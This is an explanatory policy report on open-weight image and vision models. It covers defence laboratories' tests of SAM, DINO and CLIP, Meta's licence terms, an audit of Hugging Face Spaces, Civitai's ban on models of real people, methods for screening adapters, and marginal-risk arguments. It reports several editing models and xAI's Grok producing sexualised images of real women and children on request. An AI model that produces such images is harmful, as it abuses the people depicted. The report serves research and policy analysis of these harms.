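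These figures don't justify the headline on Scimex's page that most computer-vision research "is for spying on people". A car that brakes for pedestrians, for example, also extracts data about people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that even face recognition often has harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photographs. A patent also doesn't show that anyone built or used the invention. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) more carefully says that most of the patents "can be used in surveillance technologies".

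The fivefold rise is also hard to interpret because the conference grew enormously over the same period. The study ends before the release of CLIP, DINO and SAM. It links patents to papers, and a company can use an idea from a paper even if the model was never published. The study is good evidence that vision research often concerns people and that surveillance companies could benefit from it, but it can't show how much difference publishing weights makes.

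*The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. It found public evidence of military work for 29% of them and surveillance work for another 15%. About a third of the sponsors involved in such work didn't advertise it. These percentages indicate how close computer vision research is to the military and surveillance industries, but they don't trace where any particular method was used, because a sponsor's military contract may have nothing to do with the research it supports.

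Well-meant research can help surveillance. In 2020 AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company, paid the prizes in a contest to reduce errors linked to gender and skin colour. Fewer errors protect people from false matches, but they also make the software more useful to an authority that wants to track a group it previously had trouble identifying.

### What defence laboratories have tested

There are few well-documented military uses of SAM, DINO or CLIP, and the clearest are experiments rather than systems in the field.

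*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research institute TNO, tested CLIP-style models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. The best original CLIP model named the right type 34.8% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Meta's Perception Encoder, a newer model of the same kind, scored 70.5% in the smallest version tested and 88.5% in the largest. The researchers hadn't trained any of these models on the vehicles. General improvements had made the newer model much better at a military task, although simulated rain and snow still lowered its accuracy sharply.

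Inkawhich (2025), working at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, adapted DINOv2 to synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*. SAR can image the ground at night and through cloud. Without training on such images, DINOv2 averaged 29.5% across ten tests of recognising military and civilian vehicles. Further training on about 110,000 unlabelled radar and related images from public collections raised the average to 61.6%, and adding 68,000 images similar to those in most of the tests raised it to 79.6%.

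The German defence company Hensoldt has used SAM to prepare training data. *Utilizing Grounded SAM for self-supervised frugal camouflaged human detection* (Pijarowski, Wolpert and colleagues, 2024) adapts models that find camouflaged animals to find camouflaged people in forests. Outlining a hidden figure by hand can take up to an hour, so the researchers used Grounded SAM, which combines SAM with a text-guided detector, to draw the outlines automatically. Their model performed within about 10% of one trained on the full set of hand-drawn outlines. The same kind of software can help doctors locate polyps or rescuers find survivors in snow.

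Open models did much worse in a more realistic test by a group of European defence companies and research institutes. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of public detectors, one of which uses CLIP, on 3,316 video frames from sites in France and Norway. The detectors had to find people and vehicles, some of them tiny or behind trees. The best model only approached an average precision of 30%, out of a possible 100%. The researchers concluded that a capable system still needs training on military footage, which armies can record themselves.

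None of this shows how often armies or police use these models in operations. Meta (2025) describes several American national-security uses of its AI, but all involve Llama, its language model. Garcia and Katirai explain that outsiders often can't trace a technology to a finished military or surveillance product without a leak. For example, they describe Israeli authorities' use of AnyVision's face recognition without identifying the models inside it. The shortage of public examples is therefore weak evidence that such use is rare.

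*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that policymakers have neglected surveillance and targeting because they have focused on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Surveillance and targeting don't require a comparable advance in AI capability, since recognition models are designed to find and follow things.

### Meta's licences for SAM and DINO

Meta released SAM 2 under Apache 2.0 and offers DINOv2 on the same terms. It wrote new licences for their successors: the *DINOv3 License* in August 2025 and the *SAM License* in November 2025.

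| Topic | SAM 2 and DINOv2 | SAM 3 and DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use and weapons | No restriction | Restricted |
| Surveillance | No restriction | Not named, but use must comply with privacy law |
| Passing the model on | Allowed if the legal notices stay with it | Allowed only under Meta's terms |
| How the licence ends | Meta can't revoke it | Meta can end it on breach, and the user must then delete the model |

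Both new licences contain the same military clause. It prohibits activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting military equipment and technical knowledge. It also prohibits "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls", including those "related to military or warfare purposes", espionage, and "the development or use of guns or illegal weapons".

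It is unclear which military uses the DINOv3 licence forbids. Meta may have meant to forbid all of them, but the clause could also cover only those that trade controls already prohibit. On the second reading, a Dutch laboratory could lawfully test DINOv3 on pictures of tanks if no export rule prohibited it. Inkawhich's paper, dated twelve days after the licence, includes tests of DINOv3. Whether those tests complied depends on how the clause is read and on whether Meta had given permission. He built his own models on DINOv2, which raises no such question.

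The licences are weaker on surveillance. They require users to follow "applicable privacy and data protection laws", but a police force can satisfy that condition if its government has legalised mass tracking. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence explicitly prohibits surveillance and biometric processing, although the company's image generators are much less useful for either.

Meta can also waive its own restrictions. Llama's terms prohibited military use until November 2024, when Meta opened the model to American defence agencies and contractors, according to The Intercept (2024). TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* recounts earlier reports that China had used Llama for military intelligence in breach of those terms.

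### Medicine, conservation and mapping

Stricter terms or closed weights would also affect much useful work. MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical scans, was trained on a dataset covering 10 kinds of imaging and more than 30 types of cancer, according to *ViRefSAM* (2025). Its developers, Jun Ma and colleagues, found that it cut the time two experts needed to outline adrenal tumours by more than 80%. Inkawhich cites a project that used DINOv2 to estimate tree heights from satellite images, which helps scientists study deforestation and the carbon that forests store.

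*Segment Anything for Satellite Imagery* (Scribano, Govi and colleagues, 2025) adapted SAM with LoRA to outline farm fields for mapping. The adaptation matters because these models are less reliable on images taken from above. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), an unadapted SAM 3 scored only 16.8% on a test of finding 20 kinds of object in aerial images from their names alone, though this was still 0.87 points better than the strongest rival.

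Some of these projects would be useful to an army with little or no change. *Leveraging Segment Anything Model in Identifying Buildings within Refugee Camps* (2024) uses SAM to help humanitarian organisations, but a map of shelters also shows an attacker where people live. Garcia and Katirai discuss landmine detection, including a project, partly funded by NATO, in which drones filmed trained honeybees to see where they gathered over traces of explosives. The same methods could clear minefields for advancing troops as well as for farmers after a war.

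### What a developer could still control

A developer could leave military subjects out of the training data, but others could easily add them back. Inkawhich more than doubled DINOv2's accuracy on radar images with public data. Van Woerden and colleagues raised one model's accuracy on military vehicles from 55.6% to 88.0% by training a simple classifier on 16 pictures of each type. Leaving out people altogether would be harder to reverse, but it would make the model unsuitable for road safety and much of medicine.

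A developer could also withhold the most sensitive version of a model, but it may misjudge which version that is. In Inkawhich's radar tests, a version of Meta's DINOv3 trained on ordinary web pictures averaged 30.8%. A version of the same size trained on about 500 million satellite images, which might seem the obvious one to withhold, averaged 25.6%.

It would make more sense to publish a general feature extractor but not a finished system for re-identifying people. A stalker or a small security firm might be unable to build the rest of the system, but a state or a defence company could, so withholding the finished system would mainly limit people with few resources.

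Hosting the model gives the developer more control. The developer could check who a customer is and notice an account that uploads street-camera footage day and night, although it still couldn't judge a customer by the masks the model returns. A customer can lie, and the images may not show it, since satellite pictures of a refugee camp look the same whether an aid agency or an army uploads them. Hosting would also exclude users who can't send their images to an outside server, including some hospitals. Farms often have poor internet connections, which is why Yang and Hostens compressed SAM 3.

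Clearer licence terms would be the easiest improvement. Meta could explicitly prohibit the covert tracking of individuals and state whether it means to forbid all military use. Companies such as Hensoldt, which publish their research and employ lawyers, would probably comply, but a secret police force probably wouldn't. Meta asks people to sign up before they download DINOv3, as a user points out in *Is DINOv3 allowed to use?*, but the licence lets recipients pass the weights on. Anyone who objects to the new terms can also keep using SAM 2 and DINOv2.

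Besides the model weights, surveillance requires access to cameras to follow someone across a city and a database of known faces to identify them. Rules on who may connect the cameras to the database would probably restrain a police force more than any licence term Meta could write, at least in countries where the police obey such rules.

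## Platforms that host and distribute models

Most people who want an open model look for it on a few large websites. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 models of real people by searching only Civitai and Hugging Face (*Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025). Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). A site that large can't delete copies people have already downloaded, but it can decide which models newcomers find. The platform therefore gains some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights.

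### Storing a model and running it

A platform can store a model as a file that visitors download and run on their own machines, or it can run the model itself and let visitors type a request on a web page and get a picture back. Hugging Face does both, and calls its web demos Spaces. Any user can write the program behind a Space, and visitors can use the Space for free without installing anything.

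| Power | If the platform stores the file | If the platform runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Observe use | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | Requests and pictures as well |
| Refuse | An upload or a download | Each request |
| Repair | Only the copy on the site | For every visitor at once |
| Withdraw | Only the copy on the site | The demo, for everyone who uses it |

A platform that runs a model has nearly the same powers as a developer that keeps its weights. On Hugging Face Spaces, several parties share those powers. If a student builds a Space around Qwen-Image, Alibaba, which trained the model, could build a safeguard into the weights. The student could add a filter to the page's code, and Hugging Face, which runs the model, could check the inputs and outputs, but each of the three could also leave the job to the other two.

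### The AI Forensics audit

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms, examined how often anyone does this job. For *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), it reviewed the code behind Spaces, tested the models, and ran an experiment with decoy Spaces.

The code review started with the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026, up to 100 from each. A language model, GLM-5.2, then read the source code of those that produce images or video and looked for any step that checks the visitor's request or the finished picture. Only 3% of the Spaces had code to check the picture, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph. A letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) gives the sample size as nearly 500 Spaces, so 3% is about 15. Most of these used the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

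The language model may have misread some of the code. It also couldn't detect safeguards outside the code, such as a filter run by another company whose service the Space calls, or safety training in the weights of the Space's model. A Space with no filter may do little harm if its model doesn't generate intimate images.

The researchers tested the models behind nine image-editing Spaces at the top of Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and asked it in plain words to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, as Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

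Nine models are too few to estimate how many of the platform's editors would comply, and the researchers took them from the top of a list instead of choosing at random. Stan calls them the most popular tools, but Hugging Face ranked them by "relevance", not by number of users. They are still the editors a visitor is likely to see first. The two that refused may be less safe than they look, because the researchers made only one straightforward request.

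Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing Spaces on the site for a week to find out what visitors ask for. The Spaces looked like working editors but answered every request with a generic error message. The researchers collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4 model sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

They classed 73% of the submissions, or about 790, as sexual. Of these, 83% (about 61% of all submissions) were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Women were the targets in 95% of those cases. Of all the sexual requests, 6.7%, or about 53 in a week, concerned a child.

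Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it could be too high for the site's established editors. Someone who wants to remove a background can use a well-known Space, so unfamiliar ones may attract more people looking for an editor without filters. These people may also reword a request after an error message, and each new wording counts as another submission. The researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, to protect visitors' privacy, so they can't say how many people made the 1,081 submissions.

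The experiment is stronger evidence that people bring such requests to ordinary-looking demos than it is of the exact share of requests they make up. Only 3.6% of the requests to the decoy Spaces concerned someone recognisable, so a filter that blocks famous faces would have stopped very few. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. The low share of recognisable people fits the pattern on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, where most targets weren't celebrities.

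### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. The company didn't initially answer WIRED's questions about how it enforced these rules. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though WIRED couldn't tell whether its questions were the reason.

Hugging Face later acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards for image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning pictures across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Bouchaud, however, had told WIRED that the company could easily filter what goes into and comes out of a Space.

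Hugging Face is right that filtering every Space would be hard. Each one is a program written by a stranger, which can accept requests in any form and send them to an outside service. A general filter would have to work out which data is a prompt and which is a picture in more than a million different programs. But the company could still make a large difference by starting with the few hundred image editors that visitors see first and refusing to run them unless their authors add a filter. A small nonprofit reviewed the code of nearly 500 Spaces, so Hugging Face, which owns the machines, could do the same.

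On 5 August, AI Forensics updated its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. A platform could use such a test to decide which Spaces need a filter, without monitoring every visitor.

Filters on Spaces wouldn't affect people who run models at home, but they might deter someone acting on impulse with a photograph of a classmate. A filter that blocked all nudity would also block adults who edit pictures of themselves.

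### Pressure from officials and a new owner

On 30 July, two days after AI Forensics published its findings, Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face the letter mentioned above. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had found that could make nonconsensual intimate images, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or scan pictures, and how a woman who finds such an image of herself can report the tool that made it. Hassan requested answers by 20 August.

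In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police service for reporting illegal online content, and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

On 3 September, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but gave no date for completing the deal. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and wouldn't require NVIDIA's chips. He said NVIDIA could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but made no commitment about Spaces or intimate images.

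NVIDIA has the money and some of the software to do more, such as offering people who build Spaces the kind of guardrail it lists for its own trial service. Its commercial interest is less clear. It sells the chips that run these models, so it gains when more people use them, but a scandal about abusive images could drive away business customers.

Enforcement still looked uneven in November. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had removed a language model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones online, and had not explained why it treated them differently.

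### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In early May 2025 the model-hosting platform Civitai indicated that it had to change its content rules because of pressure from payment processors, the firms that handle card payments. Later that month it banned models of real people. 404 Media attributes the ban to the processors' wish to avoid any association with non-consensual pornography. Processors can cut off the income of a site that sells subscriptions or credits, even though they have no technical control over the models it hosts.

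Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the files. Users had already begun to organise an archive, and the ban made them work faster. Volunteers downloaded models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and some used software that could transfer many at once. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy. The copies that 404 Media found therefore made up at most about a tenth of the deleted models. Other copies may exist elsewhere, but the ban probably made most of these models harder to get. Many of the re-uploads also had generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity wouldn't turn them up. People who knew where to ask could still get such models through links shared on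 the 4chan board.

The generic names also made moderation harder for Hugging Face, which prohibited sexual content made without consent but did not ban models of real people. Its moderators had to know what a model was for, and they couldn't tell that from a name like "test model". Civitai banned all models of real people, so its moderators only had to check who a model depicted. Civitai's rule is easier to enforce but also removes harmless models. Two of the re-uploaded models, for example, depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might well want to use those for satire.

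Hugging Face mostly relied on other people to find the problem models. In July 2025, Transformer's article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quoted a Hugging Face spokesperson asking people to report such content. Transformer's journalists sent the company a list of web addresses, including those of models intended for making sexual images of named celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all, and didn't ban the accounts that had uploaded many of them.

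The two companies could have prevented some of this by cooperating. Civitai gives every file a hash, so it could have sent Hugging Face the hashes of all 50,000 deleted models. Hugging Face could then have blocked uploads of identical copies, which would have made a bulk transfer much less convenient.

Moderators cannot review every model by hand. Spending one minute on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would take one person 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work. A platform that wants to find harmful models before anyone reports them therefore needs software to select models for human review.

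### Screening adapters without making pictures

A platform can check an adapter by running it and looking at the images it produces. Doing this to test for child sexual abuse material may be a crime, and no moderator should have to see the result. The uploader's description isn't a reliable substitute for testing.

Training software sometimes leaves a record in an adapter's file, but the amount of detail varies. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 adapters and found that 21% contained a detailed account of the training settings and captions. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. A platform that relied on such records would know very little about most of its adapters.

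In 2026 Africa and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposed reading the weights directly. An adapter adds a correction ΔW = BA to a layer of the base model. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this correction into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is the input pattern the layer responds to, u is the direction it adds to its output, and σ is the strength of the effect. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so u₁ is the main direction the adapter adds. The simplified adapter described earlier, ΔW = γ·w·aᵀ, has only one part, and its u₁ points along w, the direction for the new subject. Choosing a different trigger word changes the cue a, and weakening the adapter changes γ, but neither affects w.

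The screening works as follows:

1. The program calculates u₁ for each layer where the prompt influences the picture.
2. It joins these vectors into one long list. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 16 layers give 12,480 numbers.
3. A simple classifier, which has learned from adapters with known subjects, estimates what the new adapter depicts.

None of this requires a prompt, a picture or a graphics card.

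Africa and colleagues couldn't lawfully or ethically train adapters on abuse material, so they used age as a harmless substitute. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, young people or adults and tested whether the classifier could identify the age group each was trained on. Its average AUROC across the three groups was 0.993, where guessing would give 0.5. For children, AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "child" score to an adapter trained on children than to one trained on another age group.

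An earlier method, which Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues published in 2026, uses activations, the signals inside the model as it runs. The program loads the adapter into its base model, starts from random noise with an empty prompt, and removes the noise step by step. It records the activations at the network's midpoint, and a classifier learns to recognise the adapter's subject from them without using a picture. Africa and colleagues ran both methods on the same adapters.

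| What the classifier had to tell apart | AUROC, reading weights | AUROC, activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age groups | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Kinds of plant or animal | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven broad subjects, such as birds or textures | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Neither method was better at everything, and combining them raised the score on the seven subjects to at least 0.993. The activation probe needs far more computation than reading the weights. Its strongest version takes 30 steps from each of 1,024 noise samples, which requires 30,720 passes through the model for one adapter. A platform could read the weights of every upload and run the probe only on those that look suspicious.

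The weight-reading method also worked fairly well when the researchers tried to disguise an adapter. Adding random noise to the weights or storing them less precisely made little difference. When an adapter showed a person's age only after a trigger word, the overall score fell to 0.83, but the score for recognising children was still 0.96. Two other evasion techniques were moderately effective, and the researchers withheld the details.

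### What a test on age leaves open

A detector trained on age can't tell a harmful adapter from one made from family photographs of children. The harmful adapters combine children with sexual content, and nobody has shown how well the method recognises that combination. A platform could add a nudity detector and flag adapters that trigger both, but it would still need evidence that both detectors work on adapters that combine the two subjects.

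The test adapters were also simpler than real ones. Each had a single subject, while people often put several in one adapter or combine existing adapters. The classifiers work for one base model at a time, so a platform would have to train new ones whenever a new generator became popular. Africa and colleagues got similar results with SDXL and a version of FLUX.1, which suggests that retraining for each new model would take work but not new research.

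Police or a child-protection organisation with legal authority to hold such files could test the method on real adapters and publish only the error rates. Africa and colleagues say they hope law-enforcement partners will do so. Until then, the 0.993 result is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't show how many harmful adapters a platform would catch.

### How many flags would be right?

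Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a platform screens 63,288 adapters, the number in the survey, and 0.1% of them are harmful. The detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. All three rates are illustrative assumptions.

There would be about 63 harmful adapters, and the detector would catch 60 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 63,225 harmless ones, which is 632. Of the 692 flagged adapters, only about one in twelve would be harmful. The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the share of harmful adapters caught:

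| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 632 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 63 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 6 | 90% |

The researchers' results suggest a false-flag rate below 1% for unrelated subjects. They ran the age detector on 627 adapters of things such as birds and landscapes, and it didn't confidently assign any of them to an age group. With that sample size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, which would mean some 300 false flags. The sample also didn't include the hardest cases. If one harmless adapter in a hundred depicts children, perhaps for picture books or family portraits, even a perfect age detector will flag all of them, and the platform will again have 632 false flags.

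The result is still useful because searching 692 files is much easier than searching 63,288. If a moderator needs half an hour to examine each file's description, training record and uploader, checking all 692 takes about 346 hours, or roughly nine weeks for one person. The platform shouldn't delete flagged adapters automatically, since it would remove more than ten harmless ones for each harmful one. It could instead hold each flagged upload until someone has checked it. A false flag would then delay an illustrator's upload by a few days, but harmful adapters that were flagged would never become public.

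### Changing an adapter before others download it

Screening is meant for adapters whose makers intend harm, but a harmless adapter can also be misused, for example when an actor shares one of her own face and strangers use it to make sexual images. In *LoRAShield*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that the platform edit such an adapter before publishing it. The owner lists the uses she wants to prevent, and their program adjusts the adapter's weights so that it no longer works properly for those uses. The program doesn't need her training pictures.

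The edit takes about 14 seconds and little memory. At that speed one machine could process all 63,288 adapters in a little over ten days, so computation isn't much of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues tested the method against people who reword their prompts or add other adapters. They did not test it against people who retrain the adapter, and retraining has defeated many of the safeguards in base models.

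An edited adapter protects the actor only if the original stays private. It doesn't protect her from a stranger who trains an adapter on her photographs, because he won't ask the platform to restrict his. A rule like Civitai's would help her more, but only if the other large platforms adopted it too.

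## How much harm one more open release adds

After Civitai banned models of real people, some of its users moved the files to Hugging Face. Similarly, if a developer withholds a new model or safeguards it carefully, people who can't misuse that model may misuse another. To decide whether to publish a model and how carefully to safeguard it, the developer therefore needs to know how much harm its own release would add, which researchers call the marginal risk. The total amount of abuse involving open models is a poor guide to that decision.

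Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models create compared with closed models, older technology or some other reference point. For a single release, it is a subtraction:

added harm = harm with the release − harm without it

Suppose 100 people would use a new model to make intimate images of others without consent. If 80 of them would have used an existing model anyway, the release adds 20 abusers. It may also lead the other 80 to make more images. If each person would make 10 images with the old model and 15 with the new one, the total rises from 800 to 1,500. Of the 700 extra images, 300 come from the 20 new abusers and 400 from the other 80.

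The added harm also depends on how soon a competitor would have published an equivalent model. If that would have happened six months later, the release adds only six months of extra harm. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. That estimate covers AI models in general, and the gap for image models may differ.

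### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to assess marginal risk. They applied it to several kinds of misuse, including NCII.

| Step | What they found for NCII in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
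| 3. Describe the existing defences | Social media sites can remove images, and the nonprofit StopNCII coordinates removals |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Open models can learn a particular person's likeness, and beginners can then use the result |
| 5. Judge how easily society can defend itself | Stopping the spread of base models isn't feasible, but platforms can remove models built for abuse |
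| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | People will keep misusing models that are already public, often on small or anonymous platforms |

They concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. AI models have since become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, so the second judgement may no longer hold, which is why estimates of marginal risk should state when they were made.

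Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered some of the steps. Those studies could still be right about the dangers they described, but they didn't show how much open models added to those dangers.

### The argument that safeguards are futile

Some people argue that safeguarding a new open model is pointless:

1. Equivalent models without good safeguards are already public.
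2. People who want to make abusive images can switch to those models at no cost.
3. Safeguards on the new model therefore prevent nothing.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether both are true.

The claim that equivalent models are already public is most plausible for still pictures. Someone who wanted an explicit picture of a celebrity in 2026 could already use Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1 with an adapter. The claim was much less plausible for video in early 2025. The IWF's count of AI-generated abuse videos rose from 13 to more than 3,400 in 2025, the year Alibaba published Wan 2.1. Wan can't account for the whole increase, because other video models appeared around the same time, but an image generator from 2022 could not have replaced any of these video models.

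Two models that can make the same picture may not be equally easy to use. A model that runs on an ordinary graphics card is available to more people than one that needs a server, and a model that works from a single photograph saves the user from collecting twenty and training an adapter. The first open model to offer such an improvement is likely to add more harm than later models that offer the same one.

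### What it costs to switch

Kamachee and colleagues' main reply to the futility argument is that small obstacles stop many people. They compare abusive images with pirated films and music. In research they cite, removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find pirated copies.

The comparison with film piracy is limited because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, but someone who wants an intimate image of a classmate has no lawful alternative. The research also concerned search results, so it applies more directly to what Hugging Face and Civitai let people find than to safeguards in the weights. It does show that many people won't look far for something that is still available.

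Kamachee and colleagues expect obstacles to work especially well against NCII because many of the people who make it are minors. A fourteen-year-old acting on impulse may well give up if the first tool refuses. But many teenagers use an undressing app or website and never run a model themselves. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. The operator of such a site has a financial reason to spend weeks getting around a safeguard and can then serve thousands of customers. Safeguards in the weights therefore have to stop a few motivated operators to protect people from those operators' customers. App stores, search engines and payment companies are better placed to put obstacles in front of a teenager.

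Habits also make switching harder. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available tools shape what people build next. Once users have written guides and trained adapters for a model, newcomers have good reason to choose it too. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed popular for years after better successors came out. An early release with weak safeguards can therefore cause harm long after its developer has turned to other work.

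The futility argument can mislead when applied to all developers together, even if it is true for each one. Suppose ten companies publish equivalent models without safeguards, and 100 people misuse them. If any one company had withheld its model, the same 100 people would have used the other nine, so each company can truthfully put its marginal risk at zero. If all ten had withheld their models, those people would have had no such model. Marginal risk is useful to one company deciding alone, but a government setting rules for all ten should look at their combined effect. Kamachee and colleagues warn that the futility argument otherwise becomes an excuse for "a race to the bottom".

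### The users who stayed with Stable Diffusion 1

People made far fewer explicit models from Stable Diffusion 2, which had filtered training data, than from version 1. This does not refute the futility argument, because people who avoided version 2 could keep using version 1. If there were 100 would-be abusers and they all did so, nobody would misuse version 2, but there would still be 100 abusers.

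Kamachee and colleagues' counts can't rule this out, because they show which model people chose, not how many gave up. Lower misuse of one model is good evidence that its safeguards made it less attractive to abusers. To show that total harm fell, researchers would need to measure abuse across all models before and after the release, and preferably compare the change with that after a similar release without a filter.

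The filter could have reduced harm even if nobody gave up, by keeping abusers on an older, less capable model. In the earlier example, the 80 people who already had a model would have made 800 images with it instead of 1,200 with the new one. This benefit lasts only until another developer publishes a similar model with weaker safeguards.

Stability AI could have achieved more by filtering version 1, when people had no comparable open model to use instead. Safeguards matter most on the first open model with a new ability, but developers also know least at that point about how people will misuse it.

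### Which baseline to use

Black Forest Labs had Cinder test competitors' models alongside FLUX.2 to help assess "the marginal risk of our releases compared to the baseline". The tests usefully compare the models' safeguards, but they don't measure marginal risk. A model that rarely fails them can still add harm if it attracts many users or lets them do something new, and the tests didn't cover either possibility.

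Using competitors' models as the baseline also lets a developer benefit from its competitors' carelessness. If Tencent had released a safer model, the same FLUX.2 model would have looked worse.

The problem grows when every developer compares its model with the latest ones. OpenAI approved its open-weight language model gpt-oss after concluding that it was no more dangerous than existing models, a standard that Petropoulos and colleagues call "a moving target". Suppose each release increases the risk by 10% over the previous one, and every developer considers that increase acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰), though no developer has exceeded its limit.

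Developers could avoid this drift by also comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, and by publishing absolute failure rates. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI in several jurisdictions, finds no widely adopted rules for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

Kapoor and colleagues also suggest comparing publishing the weights with offering the same model only through a hosted service. They caution against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, since its safeguards can fail too. Two years later, Grok was a much stronger example of such a failure than any they had.

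### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. xAI kept the image model on its own servers and could refuse any request. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to edit photographs of women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

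*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, separately estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised.

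| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 1–7 January | 29 December–8 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The CCDH's total includes an estimated 23,000 images of children. It found 101 such images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Because that number is small, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. The CCDH also counted swimwear and underwear pictures as sexualised, so its 3 million images include many milder than those on the 4chan board. Neither count shows how many of the people pictured had agreed. Still,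 the Times's lower figure averages 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

X changed the service in stages:

- On 8 January, it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images.
- On 14 January, it said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such pictures on X in places where they are illegal, as the Deutsche Welle journalist Mahima Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026).
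- By 22 January, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.
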